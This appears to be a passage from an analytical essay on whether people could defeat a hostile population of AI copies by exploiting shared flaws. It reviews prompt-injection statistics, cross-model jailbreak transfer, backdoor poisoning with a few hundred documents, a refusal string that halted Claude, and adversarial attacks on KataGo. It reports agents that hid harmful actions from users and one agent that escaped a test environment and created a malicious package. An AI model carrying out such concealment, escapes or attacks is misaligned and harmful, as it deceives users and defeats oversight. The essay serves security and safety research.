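Models can share a serious weakness even when the average correlation between them is low. Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key on some items so that a group of judges with the same bias would all be wrong on them. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though their majority decisions became less reliable. An attacker needs only the few inputs on which the judges fail together, and these may barely affect an average over thousands of ordinary inputs.

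In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied actions instead of answers by having seven models each make trading decisions in 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. The leftover variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of similar models could not bring it below about 0.010, which is about what averaging two independent traders would give. The leftover behaviour was not necessarily all error, since it could include sensible reactions to price trends or risk.

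They then simulated markets in which copies of a single model traded alongside others that bought and sold at random. When the information was sound, the copies moved the price towards the true value, and more copies moved it closer. In another version, every copy read the same false commentary each round, which claimed that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only copies trading, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The experiment had just three runs of each condition, used a simplified market with one asset, and included no human traders for comparison. People who believed the same commentary might have done no better. Still, the copies could all fail together without any unusual flaw, because they all relied on the same false claim.

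### The problem of hard questions

Models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, so a high correlation between their failures does not show that they share a flaw. If an exam has 50 easy questions and 50 that nobody can answer, all the candidates will fail on the same 50, even if they have never met and learned from different books.

Spiro's result is especially open to this objection. He measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two people who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. His figures for human forecasters come from earlier research on other questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the models' figures. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the three models share a particular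 defect.

Zinner (2026) tried to remove the effect of question difficulty in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a study of 395 models and 27,842 questions published on the website Future Shock. The typical pair of models scored 0.498 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance. Zinner then adjusted for difficulty with a method from exam marking, which estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. After this adjustment, the typical correlation was close to zero, at −0.018. In a further test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families, with an uncertainty interval of 0.039 to 0.093.

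The study has not been peer reviewed, and outsiders cannot repeat every analysis from its published files. Only about 4 percent of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare. Even if the results hold up, the small remainder of 0.068 matters in a large group. If it can be read as a correlation, any number of such models would be equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones.

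Kohli reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about each question. The nine models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, whereas the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Difficulty explained only 7 percent of that shortfall, or 13.5 percent when he used a finer scale of difficulty. On the questions where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

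Much of this disagreement may come from how each study defines "hard". Zinner estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own failures. If every model fails a question that any child could answer, he counts the question as hard, and his adjustment for difficulty removes the shared failure. Kohli would count the same question as easy and the failure as a shared error. Kohli's definition is more useful here, because someone trying to exploit an AI's weaknesses would look for questions that are easy for people and hard for models. Zinner's result still suggests that the failures different models share come mostly from a common set of difficult questions.

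Hossain and colleagues adjusted for a third measure, the failures of weaker models. Among six leading models, the average correlation was 0.465 before the adjustment and 0.467 after it. On a second set of questions, it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. The strongest models therefore seem to share errors that weaker models do not make.

Another possible explanation is that the answer key contains errors. Good judges would all disagree with a wrong answer in the key, so they would appear to fail together. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10 percent of the reference answers and found that the correlation hardly changed. But they did this with the weaker models, which were wrong on more than a third of the items. The three leading models from different companies disagreed with the key on only about 8 percent of items, so a few errors in the key could account for much of their apparent error.

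### Blind spots and random slips

Difficulty matters less when the question is whether identical copies fail together. If a problem is too hard for the weights they share, every copy fails, whether or not other models would. But the reason for the failure matters to people who hope to exploit it, because a mathematics problem that neither the copies nor their human opponents can solve gives nobody an advantage.

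Copies share their blind spots almost completely, at least when their contexts are similar. The clearest example is GPT-5, which failed all 1,000 further attempts. A copy might avoid the failure if it had a useful document, a search tool or a way to check its answer. But the first of the five conditions for a human advantage, that the copies share the flaw, largely holds for this kind of failure.

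Unlike a blind spot, a random slip by one copy will probably not be repeated by the next copy given the same problem, so people cannot count on it happening again. The copies can also remove most slips by voting. If each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of error on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and a majority of 21 is wrong roughly once in a million. Voting does not correct a blind spot, because all 21 copies would choose the wrong answer.

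A large population of copies that checked its own work carefully would therefore make few mistakes, but most of the remaining ones would be mistakes that nearly every copy makes. Agreement among the copies would not reliably show that an answer was right. Even when Kohli's nine different models all agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. An error that survived the copies' own checks would be a good starting point for people looking for a weakness, because other copies would probably make it too.

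## Can one input mislead every copy?

People can also deliberately make a model fail by searching for an adversarial input. Such inputs exist because training covers only a tiny fraction of the texts a model could receive, and doing well on those does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest. Research on image recognition suggested two reasons why failures often lie close to ordinary inputs. One is that a model adds up very many small signals, so an attacker who nudges many of them in the same direction can change the result without a person noticing any difference in the input. The other is that models learn to rely on patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but mean nothing to people, and an attacker can alter those patterns while leaving everything else alone. Even Go programs that play better than any human have lost repeatedly to a strategy aimed at their weaknesses.

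AI agents have a further weakness, because instructions and information reach them in the same stream of text. An agent that reads an email must judge whether a sentence is an instruction from its user or part of the email. Prompt injection exploits this by placing a false instruction in something the agent will read. In its July 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that one such text on a public web page "can compromise any agent that processes it". The warning describes a possibility, and Anthropic's tests show that the result varies a great deal with the model and the task.

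### The success rate per copy

Two copies with the same context have the same chance of failing on a given input, and only the random choice of words can separate them. Copies with different contexts may have different chances. Let s be the chance that one attempt works on a copy, averaged over the contexts in a population of N copies. Then:

copies affected by one attempt each ≈ N × s

If s is 30 percent and there are 300 million copies, one attempt on each affects 90 million and leaves 210 million working. If the attacker can make k independent attempts on each copy, the formula becomes:

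copies affected after k attempts ≈ N × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

Ten independent attempts at 30 percent would affect 97.2 percent of the copies, or about 292 million, and leave about 8 million.

But the attempts may not be independent. Suppose the average is 30 percent because the attack always works in three contexts out of ten and never works in the other seven. Ten attempts would then affect the same 90 million copies as one attempt.

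Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5 fall between these two cases. The model was tested against professional attackers' prompt injections, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios in which it used a web browser. Without added safeguards, 29.7 percent of attempts succeeded, almost exactly the rate in the example. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in about 125 scenarios. Instead, all ten failed in 58 scenarios, and attempts in the remaining 71 succeeded 54 percent of the time on average.

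Other tests show the same shortfall. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an earlier model, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface. The last column of the table below is calculated from the success rate for one attempt.

| Model and test, without added safeguards | One attempt | Attempts allowed | At least one success | Expected if independent |
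|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, web browser | 29.7% | 10 | 55% | 97% |
| Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 33% | 67% |

For Opus 4.5, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts was nearly as high as it would be if the attempts were independent, but for a hundred attempts it was much lower than independence predicts. Attacks succeeded early in the easy scenarios, so further attempts mostly helped only if they worked in the harder ones. A real-world attacker might do worse still, because a copy that remembers nine strange messages may be suspicious of the tenth. Anthropic also points out that repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody notices.

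An attacker can try thousands of messages on one copy and send the whole population only the one that works. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this trial-and-error step fairly directly in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In their public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

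The organisers later reran a sample of the successful attacks. Those on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when repeated on the same model, even though fewer than one in fifty of all attempts on the Claude models had succeeded. One success on one copy is therefore strong evidence that the same text will work on another copy in the same situation, but weaker evidence that it will work on a copy doing something else.

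How well a model resists attacks can depend heavily on context. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, although attacks on the same weights often succeeded in the graphical interface. The two tests used different tasks and probably different wordings, so the interface alone does not explain the gap. Context can also change the effect of a setting. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.8 reason before acting, the success rate of attacks fell from 17.4 to 7.0 percent in coding but rose from 17.8 to 31.5 percent in the web browser.

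The copies might try to protect one another by having one copy screen what another reads. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for a similar arrangement, in which one AI checks another's software for flaws. Applied to an attack on a reader and its screener, it is:

chance both fail = (reader's average failure rate × screener's average failure rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the reader and screener tend to fail in the same cases. Suppose an attack works on each of them 60 percent of the time in half of all contexts and never in the other half. Each then fails 30 percent of the time on average. If their failures are independent within each context, both fail 18 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent if their failures were independent overall. Ghanem argues that coming from the same weights makes AIs vulnerable to the same adversarial inputs.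 His central claim is that such AIs fail together when they build, defend and test software, but this is a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly. A screener would have its own instructions, which might reduce the overlap in failures.

### Attacks that work across tasks and models

A universal attack on working copies would have to succeed in many contexts, because the copies would be doing different jobs. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Andy Zou and co-authors, 2023) showed that a computer could search for such attacks automatically. Using models with public weights, the researchers found strings of text, largely meaningless to a person, that made the models answer many different requests they would normally refuse. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. The models tested were much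 weaker than today's, and the attack only made them produce forbidden text.

An earlier public competition, in March and April 2025, tested agents that could also take actions in simulated workplaces. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that most of the successful attacks suited a particular model and task, but a significant minority needed only small changes to work elsewhere. One template, in which an attacker only had to change the harmful request, worked for 58, 50 and 45 percent of the target behaviours on three Google models, and for 33 percent on one model each from Cohere and Meta. The organisers present it as an example of an unusually general attack, so these figures are not typical. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses,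 and the organisers warn of correlated failures across AI systems.

In the most general attack in the 2026 competition, attackers told the agent that it was inside a simulation and offered it a false control panel. Dziemian and colleagues count 63 successful versions with nearly the same wording, across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Those scenarios and models form 189 pairs, so the successes cover at most a third of them. In the other pairs, the template may have failed or nobody may have tried it. The method was general, but nobody showed that one fixed text would work on every copy of a model regardless of the copy's task.

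The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to fool, also worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model, so having different weights did little to protect them. But none of the sampled attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest models to fool, worked on Opus 4.5. People who practised on a weak public model might therefore find no attack that worked on a more robust hostile one, while an attack that worked on the hostile model might well also work on the AIs people were using for their own defence.

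More recent results suggest that attacks found on other models are even less effective against the most robust ones. Anthropic tried 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between other models. The success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2 percent for a single attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. In a population of 300 million copies, 0.2 percent is 600,000. Compromising that many would be a serious security problem for an ordinary business, but it would do very little to stop a hostile population, because the other 99.8 percent would carry on.

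These attacks were not tailored to Opus 5, so they may understate what a determined attacker could do. In another test, an automated attacker optimised its texts directly against 14 tasks that Opus 5 did through a graphical interface. About 15 of 2,800 attempts worked, all in the same task. The attacker had found a real weakness, but it hardly extended to other contexts.

Filters reduce the success rate further. Anthropic's strongest safeguards check both what an agent reads and what it tries to do, and all 1,290 browser attacks on Mythos 5 failed with them on. These safeguards are separate from the model, so copies that escaped from Anthropic's servers would lack them unless they could build their own.

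### Triggers planted during training

Someone who can influence a model's training data can plant a flaw instead of searching for one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on up to 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text), including documents that taught each model to respond abnormally to a trigger. The number of documents needed was nearly the same for small and large models. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

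The number of poisoned documents needed was almost the same for every model size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025), a summary of the same research, reports that 250 documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the data. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish 250 documents, though a developer might not select all of them.

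The effect was modest. According to TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?*, the trigger made a model output gibberish, which is closer to stopping a copy than controlling it. Anthropic, which took part in the research, calls the planted behaviours simple and low-stakes. Today's leading models are also probably much larger than 13 billion weights.

A trigger would also have to survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which planted behaviours survived it, including unsafe answers, leaks of private information from the context, and denial of service, which makes the model unusable. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends this to agents that turn requests into computer commands. Triggers planted at the start of training remained in the finished agents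 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, although the later training data was clean. Without its trigger, a poisoned model produced the planted output in at most 0.06 percent of samples, so ordinary testing would probably miss the poisoning. A second way of writing the poisoned documents planted a much weaker trigger.

The experiments on agents poisoned 0.1 percent of the data, roughly 600 times the share in the 250-document result. The claim that a few hundred documents could plant a lasting trigger in an agent as capable as today's best is therefore only an inference, though a reasonable one. To use a trigger against a hostile population of AIs, people would have to plant it before that population existed and hope that training left it intact. They would also have to keep the phrase secret, because anyone else who learned it could disable the same AI while it was doing useful work.

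### A string that stopped Claude

Until 2026, anyone could stop Anthropic's model Claude with a fixed piece of text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* included a test string that made Claude refuse to continue, so that developers could check how their programs handled a refusal. According to the page, Claude would keep refusing until the developer removed or changed the refused part of the conversation.

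Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, pointed out that an outsider could place the string in a web page, support ticket or log file that Claude would later read. If a program stored the conversation and sent it back to Claude each time, one appearance of the string could keep Claude from working until a person intervened.

Aphyr's *Blocking Claude* describes putting the string on every page of a blog to discourage unwanted AI activity, after which Claude ended chats when asked about those pages. The developer had built the string to work every time, but in Aphyr's tests it worked only when the page marked it as computer code, and Claude ignored it in ordinary paragraphs. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a self-published account written in the voice of an autonomous agent, describes sessions that ended whenever a scheduled program fetched a Wikipedia discussion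 page containing the string. Nobody appears to have verified this account, but it is consistent with the other two.

The string shows that one short text can halt a widely used AI, but it probably did not exploit a flaw in the weights. Anthropic attributes this kind of refusal to classifiers, which are filters that check for policy violations while Claude responds. The string also affected several Claude models, which have different weights. If the filters caused the stop, a copy running from stolen weights on someone else's computers would have kept responding.

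The service's owner can also easily remove a stop that depends on the service. Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* no longer lists it, and recommends sending a refused request to a different Claude model. If a population could switch models in this way, an attack that stopped one model would delay its work but not necessarily end it.

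### What each effect would be worth

In a contest with a large population of copies, four kinds of effect would have very different values.

| Effect on a copy | What experiments or use have shown | What remains an inference | Value in a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says something forbidden | Common across many models and tasks | That a hostile copy would reveal a real plan | Low, unless it gives away a secret |
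| It stops | A fixed string halted Claude through its service; planted triggers made small models output gibberish | That an outsider could halt a leading model through its weights alone | High if most copies stop and stay stopped |
| It acts on a false belief | False claims about a simulation or a new session led agents to break their rules | That the belief would last and survive checking | Potentially very high |
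| It does what the attacker wants | Agents took single harmful actions in test scenarios | That an attacker could redirect many copies for a long time | Highest, but hardest to sustain |

Attacks that make an AI say forbidden things have the most evidence behind them but are usually the least useful to people. Leaks are an exception, because one copy that revealed the group's plans could help people more than many copies that used bad language. In the 2025 competition, indirect attacks, which hid instructions in material the agent read, obtained confidential information in 29.8 percent of sessions.

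A false belief could be especially useful to an attacker because the copy might go on working normally while its work served no purpose. Attackers in both competitions made false claims about the agent's situation, but the organisers could observe only what the agents did. An agent may obey the text without having a settled view on whether it is in a simulation. A copy might also drop the belief as soon as it checked a clock or asked another copy. Plain misinformation may work more reliably than a strange technical trick. In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, the trading copies all moved prices the wrong way after reading the same false commentary, which they had no reason to regard as an attack.

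There is strong evidence that redirection works for single actions. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to look for urgent emails, and a hidden instruction makes it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attackers had advantages they would rarely have against a hostile population. They could see the whole conversation beforehand, they knew exactly which action they wanted, and the agent had only one turn to act. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

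A copy may also reveal that it has been redirected. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply met the tests for concealment and similar requirements about 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Opus 4.5. Those tests concerned what a human user would notice in the final reply. Other copies might also be able to read the full record of the agent's actions, and they would have far more time than a person to do so.

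## Does greater skill remove shared weaknesses?

The models in these experiments were all far less capable than the AIs Karnofsky imagines. An AI that could outwit governments might have no such flaws, since the training that made it skilled could also have removed them. The board game Go is a good test of this idea because computers have played it better than any human for years, yet researchers have still found ways to beat them.

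In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself, and its network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. KataGo can also search ahead through possible moves before it plays, and each step of that search is called a visit. The 2022 version played about as well as a weak professional without any search, and was probably better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move.

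### How an attacker beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. The two played repeatedly, with KataGo's weights frozen so that only the attacker learned. The attacker could not read the weights, but it could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, and it used the results to plan ahead. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

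The attacker found its first flaw after 20 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip). It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a simple rule against passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against the repaired KataGo, and it found a second flaw after 2,223 GPU-days, about a hundred times as much computing as the first flaw had taken. Even so, this was only about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

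The second flaw concerns groups that form a closed ring. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and gradually fills the empty points around it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it doesn't detect the danger. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

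The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search and 97 percent when it used 4,096 visits. In tests of 50 games each, the attacker won 82 percent when KataGo used a million visits and 72 percent when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. These are in effect success rates per copy, far higher than those of most attacks on recent language models.

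Searching further helped KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But an attacker trained against deeper search set its traps further ahead. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

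Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. Its skill consisted almost entirely of leading KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged.

### Other programs and a human player

The same attacker also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never played before. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

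Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, did much better. He studied records of the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server, a customised version of KataGo. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 search visits. Other people have since used the method against several more programs.

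Pelrine understood the principle, so he could adapt it when an opponent played unexpectedly. The attacking program, however, kept predicting KataGo's replies even when it faced Leela Zero. This difference may explain why he transferred the attack so much more successfully, although he played few games. His success also suggests that programs from different developers can share a flaw that people can exploit, if someone works out what it is.

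People needed a computer to find the flaw. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it before. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, the attacking program played more than a million games against KataGo.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting some of its training games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. These made up 0.08 percent of training games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

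In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on later versions of KataGo. They trained two attackers against the December 2023 version. One used another kind of ring, and the other used an unrelated trick called the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. The gift attack worked in 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but much less often when it searched more deeply. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also describes this attack as hard for humans to learn.

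Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version. After only 293 more GPU-days of training, it won most of its games, this time with a larger ring.

The second defence was a longer arms race. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to resist an attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to resist each attack it had seen, but the final attacker still beat it. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

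The training had some effect. Two attackers that had not taken part in the arms race won 81 and 91 percent of their games when the hardened KataGo searched 512 visits per move, but only about 5 percent when it searched 4,096. But the hardened KataGo lost 66 percent of its games against the version it had started from, so the training probably made it weaker at ordinary Go.

The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. It reached the level of top human players, but the original attacker still won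 2.5 percent of games against it, and a retrained attacker won 78 percent.

For each defence, the table gives one ring attack that researchers trained to beat it. The first attack's share is 10 percent instead of 14 because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took more computing than Wang and colleagues had thought.

| Defence | Cost of the defence | New attack's win rate | Attack's computing, as a share of the target's |
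|---|---|---|---|
| None, June 2022 | None | 97% against 4,096 visits | 10% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | Under 1% of training games | 47% against 4,096 visits | 13% |
| The same, to December 2023 | Under 1% of training games | 65% against 4,096 visits; 27% against 65,536 | 13% |
| The same with newer attacks added, to May 2024 | Under 1% of training games | 75% against 4,096 visits; 56% against 65,536 | 9% |
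| Nine-round arms race | 282 GPU-days, plus about 4,100 for the practice attackers | 59% against 4,096 visits; 42% against 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 563 GPU-days to train a new program | 78% against 65,536 visits | 467% |

The last share is so high because the transformer had little training compared with KataGo, and because the figure includes all the compute used to train the original attacker. Retraining that attacker took only about 409 GPU-days.

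The compute used to train KataGo nearly doubled between June 2022 and May 2024, while the attacker's total compute rose by about two-thirds. KataGo became harder to beat in absolute terms, but an attacker could still beat it despite the extra training.

The successful ring attacks all look much the same to a human player, and Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can defend against them practically every time. KataGo had to learn almost every variation separately, even after training on thousands of examples. Its developers could easily stop any attack they already knew about, but the fix did not work against the next one.

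After the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues mainly suspected that self-play training was the cause. A program that only plays opponents identical to itself may never face a strategy that exposes its mistakes. If they are right, AI copies might have trouble finding their shared flaws by practising against each other. The copies could avoid this problem by training a separate attacker, as the researchers did.

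### Go since 2024

Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began to release in May 2024, so it is unclear whether the strongest versions still have the flaw. They cite another group's test of a hybrid of the two kinds of network. The hybrid resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he played with a two-stone head start and won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding aggressive fights. This was ordinary, careful Go, so the result does not show whether the ring attack still works. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

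The best player in the world therefore needed a two-stone advantage against KataGo, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten it after giving it a nine-stone advantage. They faced different versions of the program, and Pelrine's opponent had no training against ring attacks. Even so, the contrast suggests that a program's general strength is a poor guide to how badly it can lose to someone who knows its weakness.

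Shin's only defeat also shows a limit to preparation. He said KataGo's second move in the first game was so unusual that it made "all of my preparation over the past month useless". An attack that depends on a particular sequence of events may also fail if a copy does something unexpected. The ring attack is more robust because it works from many positions.

### What carries over from Go

KataGo's attackers had advantages that people might lack against a hostile population of AIs. They could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy that had no way to detect its repeated losses or report them. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while someone is attacking it, but did not test any. A population of AIs that kept records of its failures would have a simple form of this defence.

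People would also need something to practise on. If they had a copy of the hostile AI's weights, they could search for flaws in private, much as the Go researchers did. If they had only an older version, they might find flaws that the hostile AI doesn't share. Wang and colleagues found that an attack tuned to the newest KataGo also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but an attack tuned to a much earlier version did poorly against later ones.

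The computing needed to find a flaw could also be a serious obstacle. In Karnofsky's example, 10 percent of the training compute is 10^29 FLOP, enough to run about 30 million copies for a year. There is no reason to expect the same percentage for other AIs, and the first attack on KataGo needed only 0.13 percent. People have also found many successful attacks on language models with very little computing, by writing messages themselves. But if the flaws that take little computing to find were already gone, people might need large computing clusters and capable AIs of their own to find another.

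A Go program is in some ways unusually easy to defend. The attacker can only make legal moves, and the program trains against an opponent from the start, whereas a language model can receive almost any text. Tseng and colleagues therefore expect real-world systems to be harder to protect. However, a Go program has to keep playing, while an AI agent in a strange situation might be able to stop, consult another model or ask for more information. The cause that Tseng and colleagues suspect for the Go programs' weaknesses may also matter less for language models, which learn from a great deal of human writing as well as from practice.

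Each time the ring attack worked, KataGo lost the game. A comparable flaw in a hostile AI would be useful to humans only if it affected something the AI's plans depended on.

### Whether larger language models are harder to attack

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing an attacker needs to break the safeguards of three versions of the language model Qwen 2.5, which have 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. One method, GCG, is the automated search that produced the strings of text that worked across many requests in 2023. It needed 20 times as much computing to reach a given level of success against the largest model as against the smallest. A second method, which uses much less computing, needed only 2.8 times as much. When allowed more computing, the second method succeeded 99 percent of the time against the smallest model and 94 percent of the time against the largest.

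Much of the twentyfold rise in the computing needed for an attack could come from running a larger model, with the search itself only slightly harder. The largest model has 14 times as many weights as the smallest, and GCG runs the model repeatedly as it searches. The study concludes that size alone does not consistently make models more robust, and it cites earlier research in which attackers who used more computing predictably succeeded more often.

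Size seems to help more when developers also train a model to resist attacks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of small research models. On its main task, which used spam messages, the computing needed to train a model of N weights to a set level of resistance grew in proportion to N^0.60. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computing for defensive training, because 10^0.60 ≈ 4. Its ordinary training took ten times as much, so defence's share of the total fell with size, from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. The estimated exponents on two other tasks were lower, at 0.35 and 0.40.

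This is the best evidence here that a very capable AI could have the resources to protect itself. But the models are small, the tasks are narrow, and the result covers only a chosen level of resistance to one kind of attack. No model of any size reached that level when the researchers trained the models against a weaker kind of attack instead. Similarly, KataGo's training protected it much less against new attacks than against those it had practised on.

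Giving a model more time to think has a mixed record too. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that using more computation while answering can make a model harder to attack, and more so if earlier training has already made it robust. In an earlier test that the paper discusses, attacks on an older, unhardened model still succeeded at a high rate despite the extra computation. Search also helped KataGo but did not remove its flaw. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 resist attacks in coding but made it more vulnerable in the web browser.

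The best recent commercial models resist attacks far better than most did in 2025. It is hard to say how much of this comes from greater general ability, because developers also train these models specifically to resist attacks. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Both were leading models when they came out in 2025, so differences in training probably explain much of the gap.

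Persistence still helps attackers even against the newest of these models, as Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5 showed. A hostile population of AI copies that worked hard on its own defence would probably have fewer easily found flaws than today's models. Its remaining flaws would tend to be ones its own tests had missed, and people might have to search for a long time to find them, using a copy they could attack freely.

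## How could one attack reach the whole population?

An input that misleads one copy affects the others only if they read it too. Attackers could place the input where many copies will read it, or rely on the first copies that read it to pass it on. They could also attack something every copy runs on, such as the servers, without using the model's weaknesses.

### Placing the input where copies will read it

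The attacker first has to work out what the copies read, which might be web pages, software documentation, shared mailboxes or public code. The next step is to put the input there and wait. If f is the share of copies that read the input before somebody removes it, the earlier formula, N copies times a success rate of s, becomes:

copies affected ≈ N × f × s

If 1 percent of 300 million copies read the page (f) and the attack works on 30 percent of those (s), it affects 900,000 copies, or 0.3 percent of the population. Copies with different jobs read different things, so even 1 percent could be too high for a single page.

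An attack can reach more copies through material that many organisations use. According to a commentary in SC Media, companies run agents built on similar models and connected to similar systems, so an incident at one company can affect many others. But an attack through a public channel may still reach few systems. The same commentary mentions a malicious software package that one of Anthropic's agents created after escaping a test environment, which ran on only 15 real systems.

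AI copies in hiding could avoid reading most of what outsiders write. This would be harder if the copies were attacking people's computers, because a copy that breaks into a computer has to read the computer's replies to choose its next step. The computer's owner therefore writes part of the copy's context.

### Traps for attacking agents

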